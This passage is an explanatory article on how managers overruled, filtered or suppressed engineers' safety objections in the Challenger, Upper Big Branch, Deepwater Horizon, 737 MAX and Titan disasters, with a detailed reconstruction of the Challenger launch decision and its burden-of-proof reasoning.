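# Executives overruling engineers' safety objections: Challenger, the 737 MAX and other disasters

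## What does it mean for an executive to overrule a safety objection?

Engineers and other technical staff sometimes warn that a machine, a mine or a vessel is unsafe, and someone with more authority uses it anyway. Often nothing goes wrong, but when people die, an inquiry may reconstruct who gave the warning, who heard it and why the work continued. Five such disasters have left unusually full records. The space shuttle Challenger broke up after launching in January 1986 in far colder weather than any earlier launch. In April 2010, coal dust exploded in the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia, and two weeks later an oil well blew out beneath the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon in the Gulf of Mexico. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019. The submersible Titan, which took paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic, imploded in June 2023.

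A common summary of all five is that the engineers warned and the executives overruled them. That summary runs together three quite different events.

### Override, filtering and suppression

In an *override*, someone with authority hears a specific technical objection and decides to proceed without resolving it. In *filtering*, someone raises an objection, but it doesn't reach the person who makes the final decision. In *suppression*, people withhold or withdraw an objection because they fear the consequences.

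Suppose an engineer at a chemical plant finds that a pressure-relief valve sticks in cold weather. In an override, she tells the plant manager, who has the power to hold the restart, but he answers that the forecast is mild and restarts the plant with the same valve. In filtering, she tells her section head, who thinks the margin is ample and leaves the valve out of his weekly summary, so the plant manager restarts without hearing of it. This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. In suppression, she remembers that the last engineer to delay a restart lost his job, and she signs the inspection form without comment.

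A manager who replaces the valve before restarting has not overridden anyone, because he has resolved the objection. A manager who does override an objection may do so for different reasons. He may be sincerely mistaken, he may be making an amoral calculation (knowingly accepting a serious risk to others because the gain looks larger than the penalty), or he may belong to a group that has come to accept the sticking valve as normal, a process that the sociologist Diane Vaughan calls the normalization of deviance.

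Overrides, filtering and suppression each need a different remedy. An override calls for a limit on the person who decides, such as a second signature from someone outside the project's budget and schedule, or a rule on which side must prove its case. A confidential hotline is of little use when the chief executive has already heard the complaint and disagreed with it. Filtering calls for a route past the middle managers, such as a duty to send every unresolved dissent upward in the objector's own words. The remedies for overrides and filtering do little against suppression, because there is no objection on file to countersign or send up. In that case, staff need protection from dismissal or a way to report outside the company.

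Real cases mix the three. In 1986 the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that two of them occurred in a single night. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the shuttle's booster rockets, advised against launching below 53 degrees Fahrenheit because cold might keep the O-rings, the rubber seals in the booster joints, from closing in time. Thiokol's managers overrode them, and NASA managers who had heard the argument then kept it from the officials above them. Four senior officials, including the launch director, told the commission they had not known of Thiokol's objections. The commission thought it "highly unlikely" that fully informed decision-makers would have launched.

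That last judgement deserves some caution, since the officials were speaking after seven deaths. William Lucas directed the Marshall Space Flight Center, the NASA centre in charge of the boosters. On the morning of the launch he learned that some people at Thiokol had at first advised against flying below 53 degrees. He also saw a signed fax from the company recommending launch, considered the matter closed, and told neither of the two top programme officials. Although he was outside the formal launch chain, his case suggests that an objection can lose its force as it moves up an organisation because it is reported as already resolved.

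At OceanGate, which built and operated Titan, overruling one safety objection discouraged staff from raising others. According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025), the director of marine operations submitted an inspection report on 18 January 2018 that listed 26 components needing correction or further attention. The next day he argued his case for two hours before Stockton Rush, the chief executive, and other senior staff. OceanGate fired him four days later. The investigators concluded that the remaining senior staff learned from the dismissal to keep opposing views to themselves. Better reporting lines might have saved Challenger, but they would not have given Rush any new information, because he had heard the objection in person and made an audio recording of it.

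### How engineering organisations arrange safety decisions

Most organisations that run hazardous technology try to settle such disputes by procedure. A *design authority*, usually a chief engineer or an engineering department, is responsible for the design and must approve changes to it. Withholding approval can stop a project. OceanGate's first director of engineering testified that his refusal to sign off on the first Titan hull blocked the company's 2019 expedition to the Titanic, and that he lost his job for refusing. When a later holder of the post resigned in early 2023, Rush left it empty for that year's dives.

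*Certification* is a signed statement that a product meets its requirements. The manufacturer, a government regulator, or both may sign it. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies airliners, and it approved the first 737 MAX model on 8 March 2017. The FAA delegates part of the work to manufacturers. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) reports that the lead administrator of the Boeing unit that did this work was a Boeing vice president.

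A *readiness review* gathers the certifications and passes them upward until someone can make a *go/no-go decision*, which is a decision, at a set point, to proceed with a hazardous operation or to hold it. The shuttle programme had four levels of review:

- At Level IV, contractors certified in writing that their own parts were ready to fly.
- At Level III, project managers at the NASA centres reviewed those certificates.
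- At Level II, the programme manager in Houston received an endorsement from each part of the programme.
- At Level I, about two weeks before launch, NASA's associate administrator for space flight chaired the final review.

Forty-eight hours before launch, a management team then took over, and it met a day before launch to deal with anything new. NASA followed these steps before Challenger's last flight, but an upper level could weigh only what the lower levels wrote down. The Presidential Commission found no mention of the O-ring problem in the several inches of paper that the reviews produced.

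A *waiver* is formal permission to proceed despite an unmet requirement. Waivers are common and often sensible, since no complex machine meets every line of its specification, and putting the exception in writing at least lets other people see it. But the process can fail, as it did in the shuttle program. In July 1985, after a flight on which hot gas had eroded a backup O-ring, NASA put a launch constraint on later flights, which barred them until someone cleared the problem or waived the constraint. Lawrence Mulloy, the booster project manager at Marshall, imposed the constraints and then waived them, six times in a row before Challenger. The officials at Levels I and II didn't know about the constraint or the waivers, and no rule required anyone to tell them.

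The *regulator* is outside the organisation and can, in principle, refuse permission, but how useful that power is depends on what the regulator gets to see. *US Labor Departments MSHA cites corporate culture as root cause* (U.S. Department of Labor, 2011) reported that staff at the Upper Big Branch mine wrote hazards in an internal production book but left them out of the official examination book, and that the operator gave miners advance notice of inspections. The Titan submersible effectively had no regulator. *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169* (Transportation Safety Board of Canada, 2026) found that the Canadian transport ministry knew Titan was sailing from St. John's, did not know that no country had registered it, and gave it no oversight.

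Inside the organisation, the person weighing a safety objection is usually a project or programme manager, who answers for cost and schedule as well as safety. *Production pressure* is pressure from schedule, cost or output targets that competes with safety work, and it need not take the form of an order. During a test dive in 2015 with an earlier OceanGate submersible, an employee questioned whether the hatch was secure. The mission director let the dive go ahead anyway, with Rush as the pilot. In its own report on the incident, OceanGate blamed Rush's standing in the company and the presence of VIP guests, which together had created a "get it done" mentality.

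### Why managers may decide against an engineer

A manager who decides against an engineer has not necessarily done wrong. Engineers disagree with one another, and someone has to choose. On the night before the Challenger launch, George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, interpreted Thiokol's data differently from Thiokol's engineers, and he testified that the advisers he consulted agreed with him. Objections can be mistaken, and delay has drawbacks and sometimes dangers of its own. If every engineer could hold a launch indefinitely, few launches would happen. Even when test data show how likely a failure is, someone still has to judge how much risk the flight is worth.

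Roger Boisjoly, one of the two Thiokol engineers who argued longest against the launch, told the commission that he would never take away management's right to hear an engineer and then decide. But his colleague Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, had asked that the launch temperature be an engineering decision, not a programme manager's.

The two positions are easier to reconcile if we separate questions of fact from questions of judgement. Whether a rubber seal will close at 30 degrees is a question of fact, and seniority doesn't make a manager better able to answer it than the engineer who studied the seals. Whether to accept a known chance of failure is a judgement, and it makes sense for someone accountable to make it. Thiokol's managers treated the first question as if it were the second. They recalled a difference of opinion about what the data meant,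 which they had to settle because it was, in the commission's paraphrase, "a judgment call and therefore a management decision".

The judgement is also harder to defend when the people exposed to the risk don't know about the dispute. Donald Kutyna, an Air Force general on the commission, told Mulloy that he himself would at least mention it to the pilot if he had just had a two-hour argument about whether an airliner's wing would fall off.

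### The five cases side by side

| Case | Deaths | Who objected | Who decided | Rank | How long it took | Chief executive's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger, 28 January 1986 | 7 | Thiokol's booster engineers | Jerald Mason and three other Thiokol managers; NASA's booster managers accepted their reversal | Senior vice president and vice presidents; NASA project managers | One evening; about 30 minutes for the reversal | None recorded, at Thiokol or NASA |
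| Upper Big Branch, 5 April 2010 | 29 | Federal inspectors, through citations; the operator intimidated miners | Massey Energy's management under Don Blankenship | Chief executive and managers below him | Years of practice, with no single decision | Central |
| Deepwater Horizon, 20 April 2010 | 11 | A contractor's cement engineer; members of the rig crew | BP's wells team leader onshore and its supervisors on the rig | Middle managers and supervisors | Days for the well design, hours for the last test | None documented |
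| 737 MAX, 29 October 2018 and 10 March 2019 | 346 | Individual Boeing engineers; a production manager | Boeing programme managers | Vice president and below | Years of design, then the months between the crashes | None documented in the design; he led the response to the first crash |
| Titan, 18 June 2023 | 5 | Directors of marine operations and engineering; contractors; outside specialists | Stockton Rush | Chief executive, co-founder and pilot | A two-hour meeting in 2018, then five years of further warnings | Central; he piloted the last dive |

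Chief executives were central in two of the five cases, at OceanGate and at Massey Energy, the coal company that owned Upper Big Branch through a subsidiary. In the other three, people well below the chief executive made most of the documented decisions. On the Deepwater Horizon, some of these people were supervisors on the rig, who would not normally be called executives.

Chief executives kept close control of operations at both OceanGate, which had only a little over 30 employees at its height, and Massey, which employed thousands, so such control isn't limited to small firms. The U.S. Coast Guard concluded that Rush, OceanGate's chief executive, had also deliberately sidelined his board. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada put less emphasis on Rush and traced OceanGate's poor risk management to the company's structure and composition, along with power dynamics and psychological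 factors. The two accounts are compatible, though they point to different remedies.

Rank matters because it determines who is left to appeal to. Several people above a project manager might reverse his decision, but a chief executive has only the board, the regulator and the courts above him. The last column is limited evidence of a chief executive's innocence, however, because one who sets the budget and the delivery dates may shape a decision that doesn't carry his name.

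Two rows in the table need explanation. The 2018 and 2019 warnings at OceanGate concerned Titan's first hull, which the company retired after an inspection found a crack. Later warnings concerned the replacement hull, which imploded. "Override" fits Upper Big Branch poorly because the U.S. Department of Labor described standing policies of intimidation and concealment, which are closer to suppression.

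### What the records can and cannot establish

Most of the evidence comes from public inquiries, which are limited by what they can compel people to provide. The Coast Guard's investigators learned of large amounts of video about Titan, but much of it belonged to foreign citizens whom they could not subpoena. They also could not question Rush, who died on the dive. The Washington Times (2025) reported that their findings could have led to criminal charges had he lived.

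Court findings must meet a stricter standard of proof, but a verdict covers only the charges. In 2015 a federal jury convicted Blankenship of conspiring to violate mine safety standards. Prosecutors had not charged him with causing the explosion, so the jury did not decide whether he caused it.

Internal papers, whether leaked or demanded by investigators, are valuable because they date from before anyone knew the outcome. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure obtained an estimated 600,000 pages from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others, and whistleblowers gave it more. But whoever leaks or quotes a message chooses which one to show, and the conversation around it may be lost. The committee's Democratic staff, who wrote the report, chose what to quote in it.

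Memoirs such as McDonald's (2009) can describe what happened in a room when no document recorded it, but their writers have reputations to protect and are often recalling events from long ago. Even within weeks of the Challenger launch, two NASA managers who had been on the same afternoon call with Thiokol gave the commission different accounts of it. Judson Lovingood recalled the company recommending a delay, while Stanley Reinartz recalled it raising some questions.

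## How was the engineers' advice against launching Challenger reversed?

Morton Thiokol built the shuttle's boosters in segments so that it could send them by rail from Utah to Florida, where crews stacked them. At each joint assembled in Florida, called a *field joint*, a tongue on the rim of one segment fitted into a groove on the next. Two rubber O-rings, each about a quarter of an inch thick, ran around the joint to keep the burning gas inside, and putty shielded them from the heat. The second ring was a backup in case the first failed to seal.

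When the motor ignited, the pressure made the casing bulge. The joint was stiffer than the walls on either side, so the tongue and the inner lip of the groove bent apart, contrary to Thiokol's design. Engineers called this *joint rotation*. It widened the gap just as the gas arrived, so the first ring had to slide across its groove and fill the gap within a fraction of a second. If it was too slow, only the backup ring could stop the gas. Thiokol estimated that the backup would seal during the first 170 milliseconds after ignition, but had only a slight chance of sealing after 330.

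Cold makes an O-ring's rubber harder and slower to spring back, and it thickens the grease around the ring. Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly compared sealing a joint with a cold O-ring to trying to push a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. In 1985 Thiokol squeezed O-rings between metal plates, then separated the plates about as fast as the joint would open. At 100°F the rubber stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it still had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test. Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center later argued that in a real motor the gas pressure would force even a cold ring into place.

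### What NASA and Thiokol already knew about the joint

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident recounted in *An Accident Rooted in History* (1986) that a pressure test in 1977 first showed the joint opening. In October 1977, Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable. His branch chief, John Miller, sent two memos of protest over the next 15 months, and the commission found no reply to either. Thiokol blamed the leaks in the test on repeated pressure cycles and pointed to full motor firings with no leaks.

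Marshall's managers sided with Thiokol against NASA's own engineers, who were the first to lose an argument over this joint. Andrew Dunar and Stephen Waring (1999), in *The Challenger Accident*, a chapter of the Marshall center's history, explain that the managers thought the contractor knew more about solid rockets than their own staff did.

In December 1982, after more tests, Marshall conceded that the backup ring might not work once the joint had rotated. It reclassified the joint as "Criticality 1", which meant a single failure could destroy the shuttle and kill the crew. NASA's rules required a backup for such parts, so in March 1983 officials at Levels II and I, the two highest levels of shuttle management, signed a waiver. They do not seem to have been alarmed. Glynn Lunney, then the Level II programme manager, testified that he expected the backup to work except when the parts fitted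 together unusually badly.

By then hot gas had burned an O-ring on the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, though the designers had expected no burning. After more damage in February 1984, Thiokol calculated that the gas could burn away at most 0.090 inch of a ring and showed that the ring would still seal after losing 0.095 inch. NASA kept flying with that margin of about 5 percent.

In January 1985, a shuttle launched with its O-rings at 53°F, the coldest of any launch until Challenger's last. Soot blew past the first ring in two field joints, and for the first time heat reached a backup ring. Boisjoly found the grease between the rings as black as coal. Thiokol told Marshall that low temperature had made such leakage more likely, yet called the condition "not desirable but ... acceptable". Two weeks later, Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster project manager, did not mention temperature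 when he briefed Level I.

The launch constraint of July 1985, which Mulloy waived for six flights in a row, applied to the booster's nozzle joint, not the field joint that failed on Challenger. On a flight that April, the primary O-ring in a nozzle joint had never sealed. It lost 0.171 inch to erosion, almost twice the calculated maximum, and gas eroded the backup ring as well. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, suggested to Mulloy that this cast doubt on the similar calculation for the field joints. He answered that a weak leak check had let a faulty ring through, and that Marshall had since raised the test pressure. The waivers are good evidence of how NASA treated O-ring damage, but NASA had never imposed a launch constraint on the field joint for Mulloy to waive.

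Six months before the accident, Boisjoly had drawn the same connection as Ride. On 31 July 1985 he wrote to Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, that if a field joint failed as the nozzle joint had, its survival would be a "jump ball" and the result could be loss of life. Thiokol formed a task force to redesign the seals. According to Dunar and Waring, five of the company's 2,500 engineers worked on it full time. Robert Ebeling, a manager on the task force, came to think that Thiokol should ship no more motors until it had fixed the joint. He told the commission that he had said so, but "not to the right people".

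On 19 August 1985, Marshall and Thiokol briefed officials at NASA headquarters on every known case of O-ring erosion. They ranked the field joint as the highest concern but advised that it was safe to keep flying. Marshall had apparently told Thiokol to delete from the conclusions a sentence saying that cold made the sealing problem worse.

### 27 January 1986

NASA called off that day's launch at 12:36 p.m. Eastern time because of crosswinds at the launch site and rescheduled it for 9:38 the next morning. NASA was the first to raise the question of cold, when a Marshall manager asked Thiokol at about 1:00 whether the forecast temperatures worried the company. Ebeling gathered the engineers in Utah at about 2:30. He recalled that after an hour's discussion they were adamant that the temperatures were far below anything in their data.

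At about 4:00 Ebeling called Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site. McDonald got a forecast of 22°F overnight and 26°F at launch time, and asked for a proper engineering presentation with Lund involved. The first teleconference began at 5:45. Thiokol thought NASA should wait until at least noon, but some of the right people were missing, and the participants agreed to talk again that evening.

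At 6:30 Judson Lovingood, the deputy manager of Marshall's shuttle projects office, told his superior, Stanley Reinartz, that NASA should not launch if Thiokol held to its position. He also suggested warning Arnold Aldrich, who had succeeded Lunney as programme manager at Level II. Reinartz did not warn Aldrich, and he later confirmed to the commission that this had been his decision.

The second teleconference began at 8:45 and connected 34 people in Utah, Alabama and Florida. Thiokol's engineers presented their charts, some of them handwritten. Boisjoly based his argument on the soot from the cold January 1985 flight. Someone on the line pointed out that a flight in October 1985, at 75°F, had also shown soot. Boisjoly replied that the soot from the January flight was much worse, but when the others asked him to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. Lund then gave the engineers' written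 recommendation not to launch unless the O-rings were at 53°F or warmer. Mulloy asked Joe Kilminster, the vice president who ran Thiokol's booster programme, what he recommended, and Kilminster said he could not recommend a launch either.

If the call had ended there, Challenger probably would not have launched the next morning. George Hardy, Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering, said he would not launch against the contractor's advice. He also said the advice appalled him, although he later explained that he meant Thiokol's reading of some of the data.

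Mulloy argued that NASA had accepted since 1982 that the joint might depend on a single ring, and that nothing in the charts changed that. He said that if the first ring was slow to seal, gas would get past it early enough to seat the backup. He also objected to creating a new temperature limit on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one. Witnesses remembered him asking whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Mulloy accepted that he might have used some of those words but doubted that anyone in Utah had heard them.

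At about 10:30 Kilminster asked for five minutes off the line. Before the Utah group went off the line, McDonald urged his colleagues to consider Hardy's point that the backup ring was already in position to seal. He later said he had wanted to draw attention to the danger to the first ring, but most listeners, including his own company's managers, thought he was supporting the launch.

The caucus lasted about 30 minutes. Jerald Mason, the senior vice president in charge of the Utah plant, began by saying that a management decision was necessary. Arnold Thompson, an engineer who supervised the design of the motor cases, sketched the joint on a pad for the managers, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot. Each stopped when he saw that he wasn't persuading them. By Boisjoly's account, no engineer spoke in favour of launching. Mason, Lund, Kilminster and Calvin Wiggins, who managed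 Thiokol's space division, then decided among themselves. Mason asked Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat", and Lund withdrew his objection.

In Florida, McDonald spent the half hour arguing with Mulloy and Reinartz. He could see why they disputed 53°F, but not how they could accept a launch below 40°F, which he understood to be the lowest temperature the motor was qualified for. Mulloy replied that the limit applied to the propellant's average temperature, which was 55°F. McDonald called that asinine, because that much propellant would cool by only a few degrees even in air at 100 below zero.

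At about 11:00 Kilminster came back on the line and read out a recommendation to launch. He said the cold was a concern but the data were inconclusive. He also said the first ring could survive three times the worst erosion previously seen (Mulloy later put it at two and a half), and that the backup ring would seal if the first did not. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

Neither reason fully answered the engineers. The erosion margin concerned how much rubber a ring could lose, but the engineers feared that a cold ring would not move in time. The second reason relied on a part that, under NASA's own classification, could not be counted on. The managers did have some evidence on cold, since a ring had sealed quickly enough in two tests at 30°F, but those tests used a rig rather than an actual joint. The coldest test Mulloy knew of that included both rings and putty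 was at 40°F.

### Was it a calm judgement or a response to pressure?

Lund and Mason remembered an unemotional, rational discussion that came down to a judgement call. Mason said Marshall's remarks had made little difference to him and had probably affected the engineers more than the managers.

Boisjoly left the room "feeling badly defeated". He thought that the managers had made a very tough decision under heavy pressure, and that none of them had asked for his view when they drew up the final chart. But he accepted management's right to decide after hearing its engineers, so he saw no point in doing anything more.

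The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a discussion can be polite, even careful, while one side is looking for a way to agree with its customer. Lund's testimony suggests that something like this happened. Hardy's reaction had made Lund wonder what he had missed, and both Lund and Boisjoly felt that Marshall wanted them to prove the launch unsafe. No one produced new evidence about the effects of cold during the caucus. The main additions to the discussion were the tests on rings with pieces cut out and the argument about the backup ring.

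In *The Contributing Cause of The Accident*, the Presidential Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at Marshall's urging, against their engineers' views, "to accommodate a major customer". On 26 December 1985, while Thiokol was negotiating its next contract, NASA had announced rules under which other companies could bid for part of the booster work. Dunar and Waring say the commission overlooked this prospect of competition, which they argue gave the managers a reason to please NASA. They also cite the sociologist Diane Vaughan on Thiokol's existing contract, which offered fees of up to 14 percent of its value for low cost and prompt delivery, but at most 1 percent for safety.

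That evidence shows a motive, but not that anyone acted on it. When the commission asked Boisjoly where the pressure had come from, he pointed to the comments on the teleconference and did not mention the contract. Thiokol would also have faced a large penalty if a shuttle was lost. Fear of losing the contract could also have been a reason for caution, since Boisjoly had warned in July 1985 that NASA might give the work to a competitor if the company was slow to fix the seals.

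The case for schedule pressure is similarly mixed. NASA had already postponed the flight four times, and Mulloy's remark about April sounds like impatience. But the Marshall managers denied pressing Thiokol to change its advice, and it was Kilminster who asked for the caucus. Frank Adams, Mulloy's deputy, said the questioning was no different from what he had heard in thousands of other meetings. Others noticed a difference. William Riehl, a materials engineer at Marshall, wrote in his notes that evening, "did you ever expect to see MSFC want to fly when MTI-Wasatch didn't?" (MSFC was Marshall, and MTI-Wasatch was Thiokol's Utah division.)

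### What the officials above Marshall did not hear

Thiokol's managers had overruled their engineers by 11:00 p.m. At NASA, Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich at about 11:30 to say that rough seas had driven back the ships that were to recover the boosters, so NASA might lose some parachutes and other parts. They did not mention the O-rings or the two-and-a-half-hour discussion they had just had about them.

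Mulloy told the commission that the dispute was a matter for Level III, his own level, which had resolved it. No written launch rule covered the temperature of the joint, so he believed he had no duty to report the dispute. Cecil Houston, Marshall's resident manager at the launch site, thought Aldrich should have been told, and said that "we had always done it before". He suspected that rivalry between NASA centres was part of the reason for not telling Aldrich, who worked for the Johnson Space Center.

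Marshall's managers did not know everything that had happened in Utah, because the line had been on mute during the caucus and the engineers said nothing when Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed. But Mulloy and Reinartz had strong reason to doubt that Thiokol was united. After the teleconference, McDonald told them that he would cancel the launch if the decision were his, citing the O-rings, rough seas and the ice on the pad. He added that he would not want to explain the decision to launch to a board of inquiry. They told him that it was not his concern and that they would pass his points on as advice.

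Some objections inside Marshall also went unheard. During the caucus, Hardy consulted his senior advisers and asked them not to let him make "a dumb mistake", but he did not poll everyone in the room. Ben Powers, a motor engineer, had told his boss and the boosters' chief engineer that he fully supported Thiokol's first recommendation. Neither man told Hardy. Powers said he did not speak up himself because "you don't override your chain of command".

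The next morning an inspection crew measured a surface temperature of about 8°F near the lower end of the right booster. No launch rule covered surface temperature, so the crew did not report the reading. The shuttle lifted off at 11:38 a.m., with its O-rings at an estimated 31°F. The lower field joint on the right booster leaked. The external fuel tank ruptured 73 seconds into the flight, and Challenger broke apart.

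The commission wrote in its opening paragraph that the launch would have been "highly unlikely" if the decision-makers had been given a full account. Its formal finding was weaker. There it said that with clear reporting of the engineers' doubts "it seems likely" that the launch "might not have occurred when it did". Gene Thomas, the launch director, was more definite and said that NASA would not have launched below 53°F. Reinartz doubted that telling Aldrich would have changed anything, since by then Thiokol and Marshall had both agreed to proceed.

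### Rockwell's concern about ice

The same officials did hear a warning that morning in a second dispute, over ice on the launch tower. NASA had let water run through the launch pad's pipes overnight to keep them from freezing, and much of it had turned to ice on the tower. Rockwell International, which built the orbiter, feared that the engines would throw ice against the craft's heat-resistant tiles. Rocco Petrone, the president of Rockwell's shuttle division, told his managers in Florida to make sure NASA understood that the company considered the launch unsafe.

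Rockwell's message about the ice was less clear by the time it reached Aldrich. At a 9:00 a.m. meeting, Robert Glaysher, a Rockwell vice president, said that the company could not assure NASA that it was safe to fly. Aldrich remembered Glaysher describing a small extra risk that nobody could quantify, and said Glaysher had not asked him to stop the launch. Aldrich decided to proceed because three NASA engineering managers had studied the likely path of the ice and recommended launching.

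The commission found that ice had not caused the accident. It did not treat Aldrich's decision as overruling Rockwell, because it judged Rockwell's position too ambiguous to count as a recommendation against launching. It still called the decision to launch "questionable". The episode is some evidence against the belief that these officials would have stopped the launch over any serious doubt. It is not closely parallel to the Thiokol dispute, though, because Thiokol's first recommendation was unambiguous and gave a specific temperature.

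### The Marshall history's dissent

Dunar and Waring argue that the commission oversimplified what had happened by blaming poor communication and management at Marshall. They say Marshall's managers had studied the joint for years, sincerely concluded that it was not hazardous, and reported that conclusion upward. In their account, the managers left out contradictory details because they were confident, not because they were hiding a danger, and they could not have warned anyone about a hazard they did not believe in. Dunar and Waring attribute the failure to weak engineering analysis, since neither Marshall nor Thiokol had plotted O-ring damage against temperature for every flight.

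The waiver of 1983 and the headquarters briefing of August 1985 show that senior officials knew the backup ring was unreliable and that hot gas was damaging the seals, yet they let the flights continue. Poor communication alone can't explain that. The gradual acceptance of damage looks more like what Vaughan calls the normalization of deviance.

The argument is weaker for the final night. Mulloy's confidence may explain why he saw no need to tell Aldrich about the teleconference, but Aldrich still had no chance to judge the matter himself. The chapter is also the center's own history, and it relies heavily on what Marshall's staff said after the accident. To their credit, Dunar and Waring include material that hurts their case, such as Houston's remark about the rivalry. They also quote a 1988 interview in which Mulloy discussed the nozzle joint that had lost its first ring in April 1985.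 He said that if there was a fatal error, it was the decision to accept that damage and keep flying.

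## Who has to prove what before a go decision?

Before most launches, Thiokol's engineers had to show NASA that their boosters were ready to fly, but on the night of 27 January 1986 they had to prove the opposite. Boisjoly told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that a colleague had summed it up best by saying "it was up to us to prove beyond a shadow of a doubt" that launching was unsafe. Lund, who withdrew his objection that night, testified that "the roles kind of switched" and that he didn't realise it until several days later. He and his colleagues had looked for a way to prove that the motor would not work, and they couldn't find one.

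The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the commission, pointed out that no such proof was possible. The shuttle's boosters had six field joints in total, and only one failed on Challenger. Feynman told Boisjoly that if he had proved that all the seals would fail, he would have been wrong, because five of them didn't, and Boisjoly agreed. Boisjoly had argued that the cold was a reason to expect more risk, but he had not predicted that any particular joint would leak.

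The *burden of proof* is the duty to make the case, either that it is safe to proceed or that it is not. Not everyone on the Challenger call thought the burden had shifted. *Representation and Misrepresentation* (Robison, Boisjoly, Hoeker and Young, 2002) quotes Thiokol's Brian Russell, who thought the discussion was very much like an ordinary readiness review. It also quotes Hardy, who said that no one in their right mind would knowingly accept extra risk to save a few hours.

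Both views could be sincere, because the two sides disagreed about what was new. NASA had already approved the joint and flown it 24 times, so Mulloy thought Thiokol was asking for a change and had to justify it. The engineers thought the old approval did not cover a launch more than 20 degrees colder than any before it.

Even so, the two recommendations that night did not get equal scrutiny. In his account in the Online Ethics Center's *A Management Decision Overrides a Recommendation Not to Launch*, Boisjoly says that people on the call asked him several times to quantify his concern, but that NASA accepted Kilminster's later recommendation to launch "without any probing discussion". Boisjoly is not a neutral witness, but the second recommendation supports his account. It called the temperature data inconclusive and recommended launching anyway, although under the usual rule inconclusive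 data would have prevented the launch.

### How much risk justifies going ahead

Suppose a disaster would cause a loss of L, a delay would cause a loss of D, and the chance of disaster is p. The average loss from going ahead is pL, so going ahead is justified only if pL is less than D, which means p must be less than D/L. If a disaster is 1,000 times as bad as a delay, the chance of disaster must be below 0.1%.

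Under the rule "prove it is safe", managers need evidence that the risk is below that line before they go ahead, whereas under "prove it will fail" they go ahead unless disaster is nearly certain. The table shows what a manager should do under each rule.

| What the evidence supports | If the side for going must prove safety | If the objectors must prove failure |
|---|---|---|
| A risk of 0.01% | Go | Go |
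| A risk of 5% | Hold | Go |
| A risk anywhere between 0.01% and 20% | Hold | Go |
| Near-certain failure | Hold | Hold |

The rules lead to the same decision only when the evidence is extreme, and engineers' evidence on the eve of a launch rarely is. In the third row, nobody knows whether the risk is acceptable, so the default rule determines the decision. The second row is more troubling because the engineer knows the risk is fifty times too high but can't prove that this launch will fail, since 19 out of 20 such launches would succeed.

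A manager with a trusted estimate of the risk could compare it with the threshold. The burden of proof matters most when nobody can quantify the risk, as Boisjoly could not. It then makes sense to favour the less harmful mistake, which with these figures is a needless delay, a loss of 1 compared with 1,000 for a needless disaster.

The calculation does not always favour waiting. Delay can be dangerous, as it is for an aircraft running out of fuel. D is then large, and a higher risk may be worth taking. Delay is also worth less if it reduces the danger without eliminating it. If waiting would lower the risk from p to q, the manager should compare D/L with p − q.

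The decision also depends on how the manager weighs other people's losses. He answers for a delay himself, but the crew suffer most of the harm in a disaster. If he gives their loss a tenth of its proper weight, the risk of disaster he will accept rises from 0.1% to 1%, and he may never notice the change.

A run of successful flights is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. If every flight has the same chance p of ending in a loss, the chance of 24 flights without one is (1 − p)²⁴, which is 5% when p is about 12%. So at the usual 95% confidence, 24 successful flights rule out only loss rates above about 12%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 flights without a loss.

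Other rockets gave little reason to expect such a low failure rate. After the accident, the National Research Council's Committee on Shuttle Criticality Review and Hazard Analysis Audit reviewed NASA's methods in *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure*. It put the long-run rate of catastrophic failure for a mature solid rocket motor at 1 in 50, or about 1 in 25 for a vehicle with two. A shuttle with that failure rate would still have had better than a one-in-three chance of getting through 24 flights. Mulloy correctly objected that NASA had launched 24 times without a temperature limit, but those launches proved very little about a launch at 31°F.

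### What the O-ring records could show

NASA's managers asked Boisjoly for numbers that the agency had shown little interest in collecting. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) blamed NASA's resistance to probabilistic risk analysis, and quoted Will Willoughby, the agency's former head of reliability, as saying that "statistics don't count for anything."

Some useful data existed from seven earlier flights on which hot gas had burned, heated or leaked past O-rings in the field joints. On a graph of damage against temperature, those flights form a rough U. The coldest, at 53°F, had the most damage, but the warmest, at 75°F, had more than the flights in between. Someone looking only at that graph could reasonably conclude that temperature made no difference.

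The link between cold and joint damage appears when the undamaged flights are plotted too. Simonoff (1999) lists joint temperatures for 23 flights before Challenger. All four flights launched with joints below 65°F had damage, compared with three of the 19 warmer flights. If temperature had been irrelevant, the chance of all four of the coldest flights being among the seven damaged ones would have been about 1 in 250. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the 65°F cut-off was chosen after looking at the results.

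*Challenger*, Cherry's statistics handout from the University of Waterloo, reprints the introduction to a 1989 paper in which Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley tried to estimate the probability of disaster from these records. They used logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve to yes-or-no outcomes, here whether a ring was damaged at a given temperature. They then estimated the chance that damage would make a whole joint fail. At 31°F, they put the chance of a catastrophic failure at 13% or more. Waiting for a 60°F day would have cut it to about 2%.

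The National Research Council panel's worked example shows how such an estimate comes together. At the leak-test pressure NASA was using by 1986, its fitted curve was

ln(p / (1 − p)) = 8.3 − 0.17t

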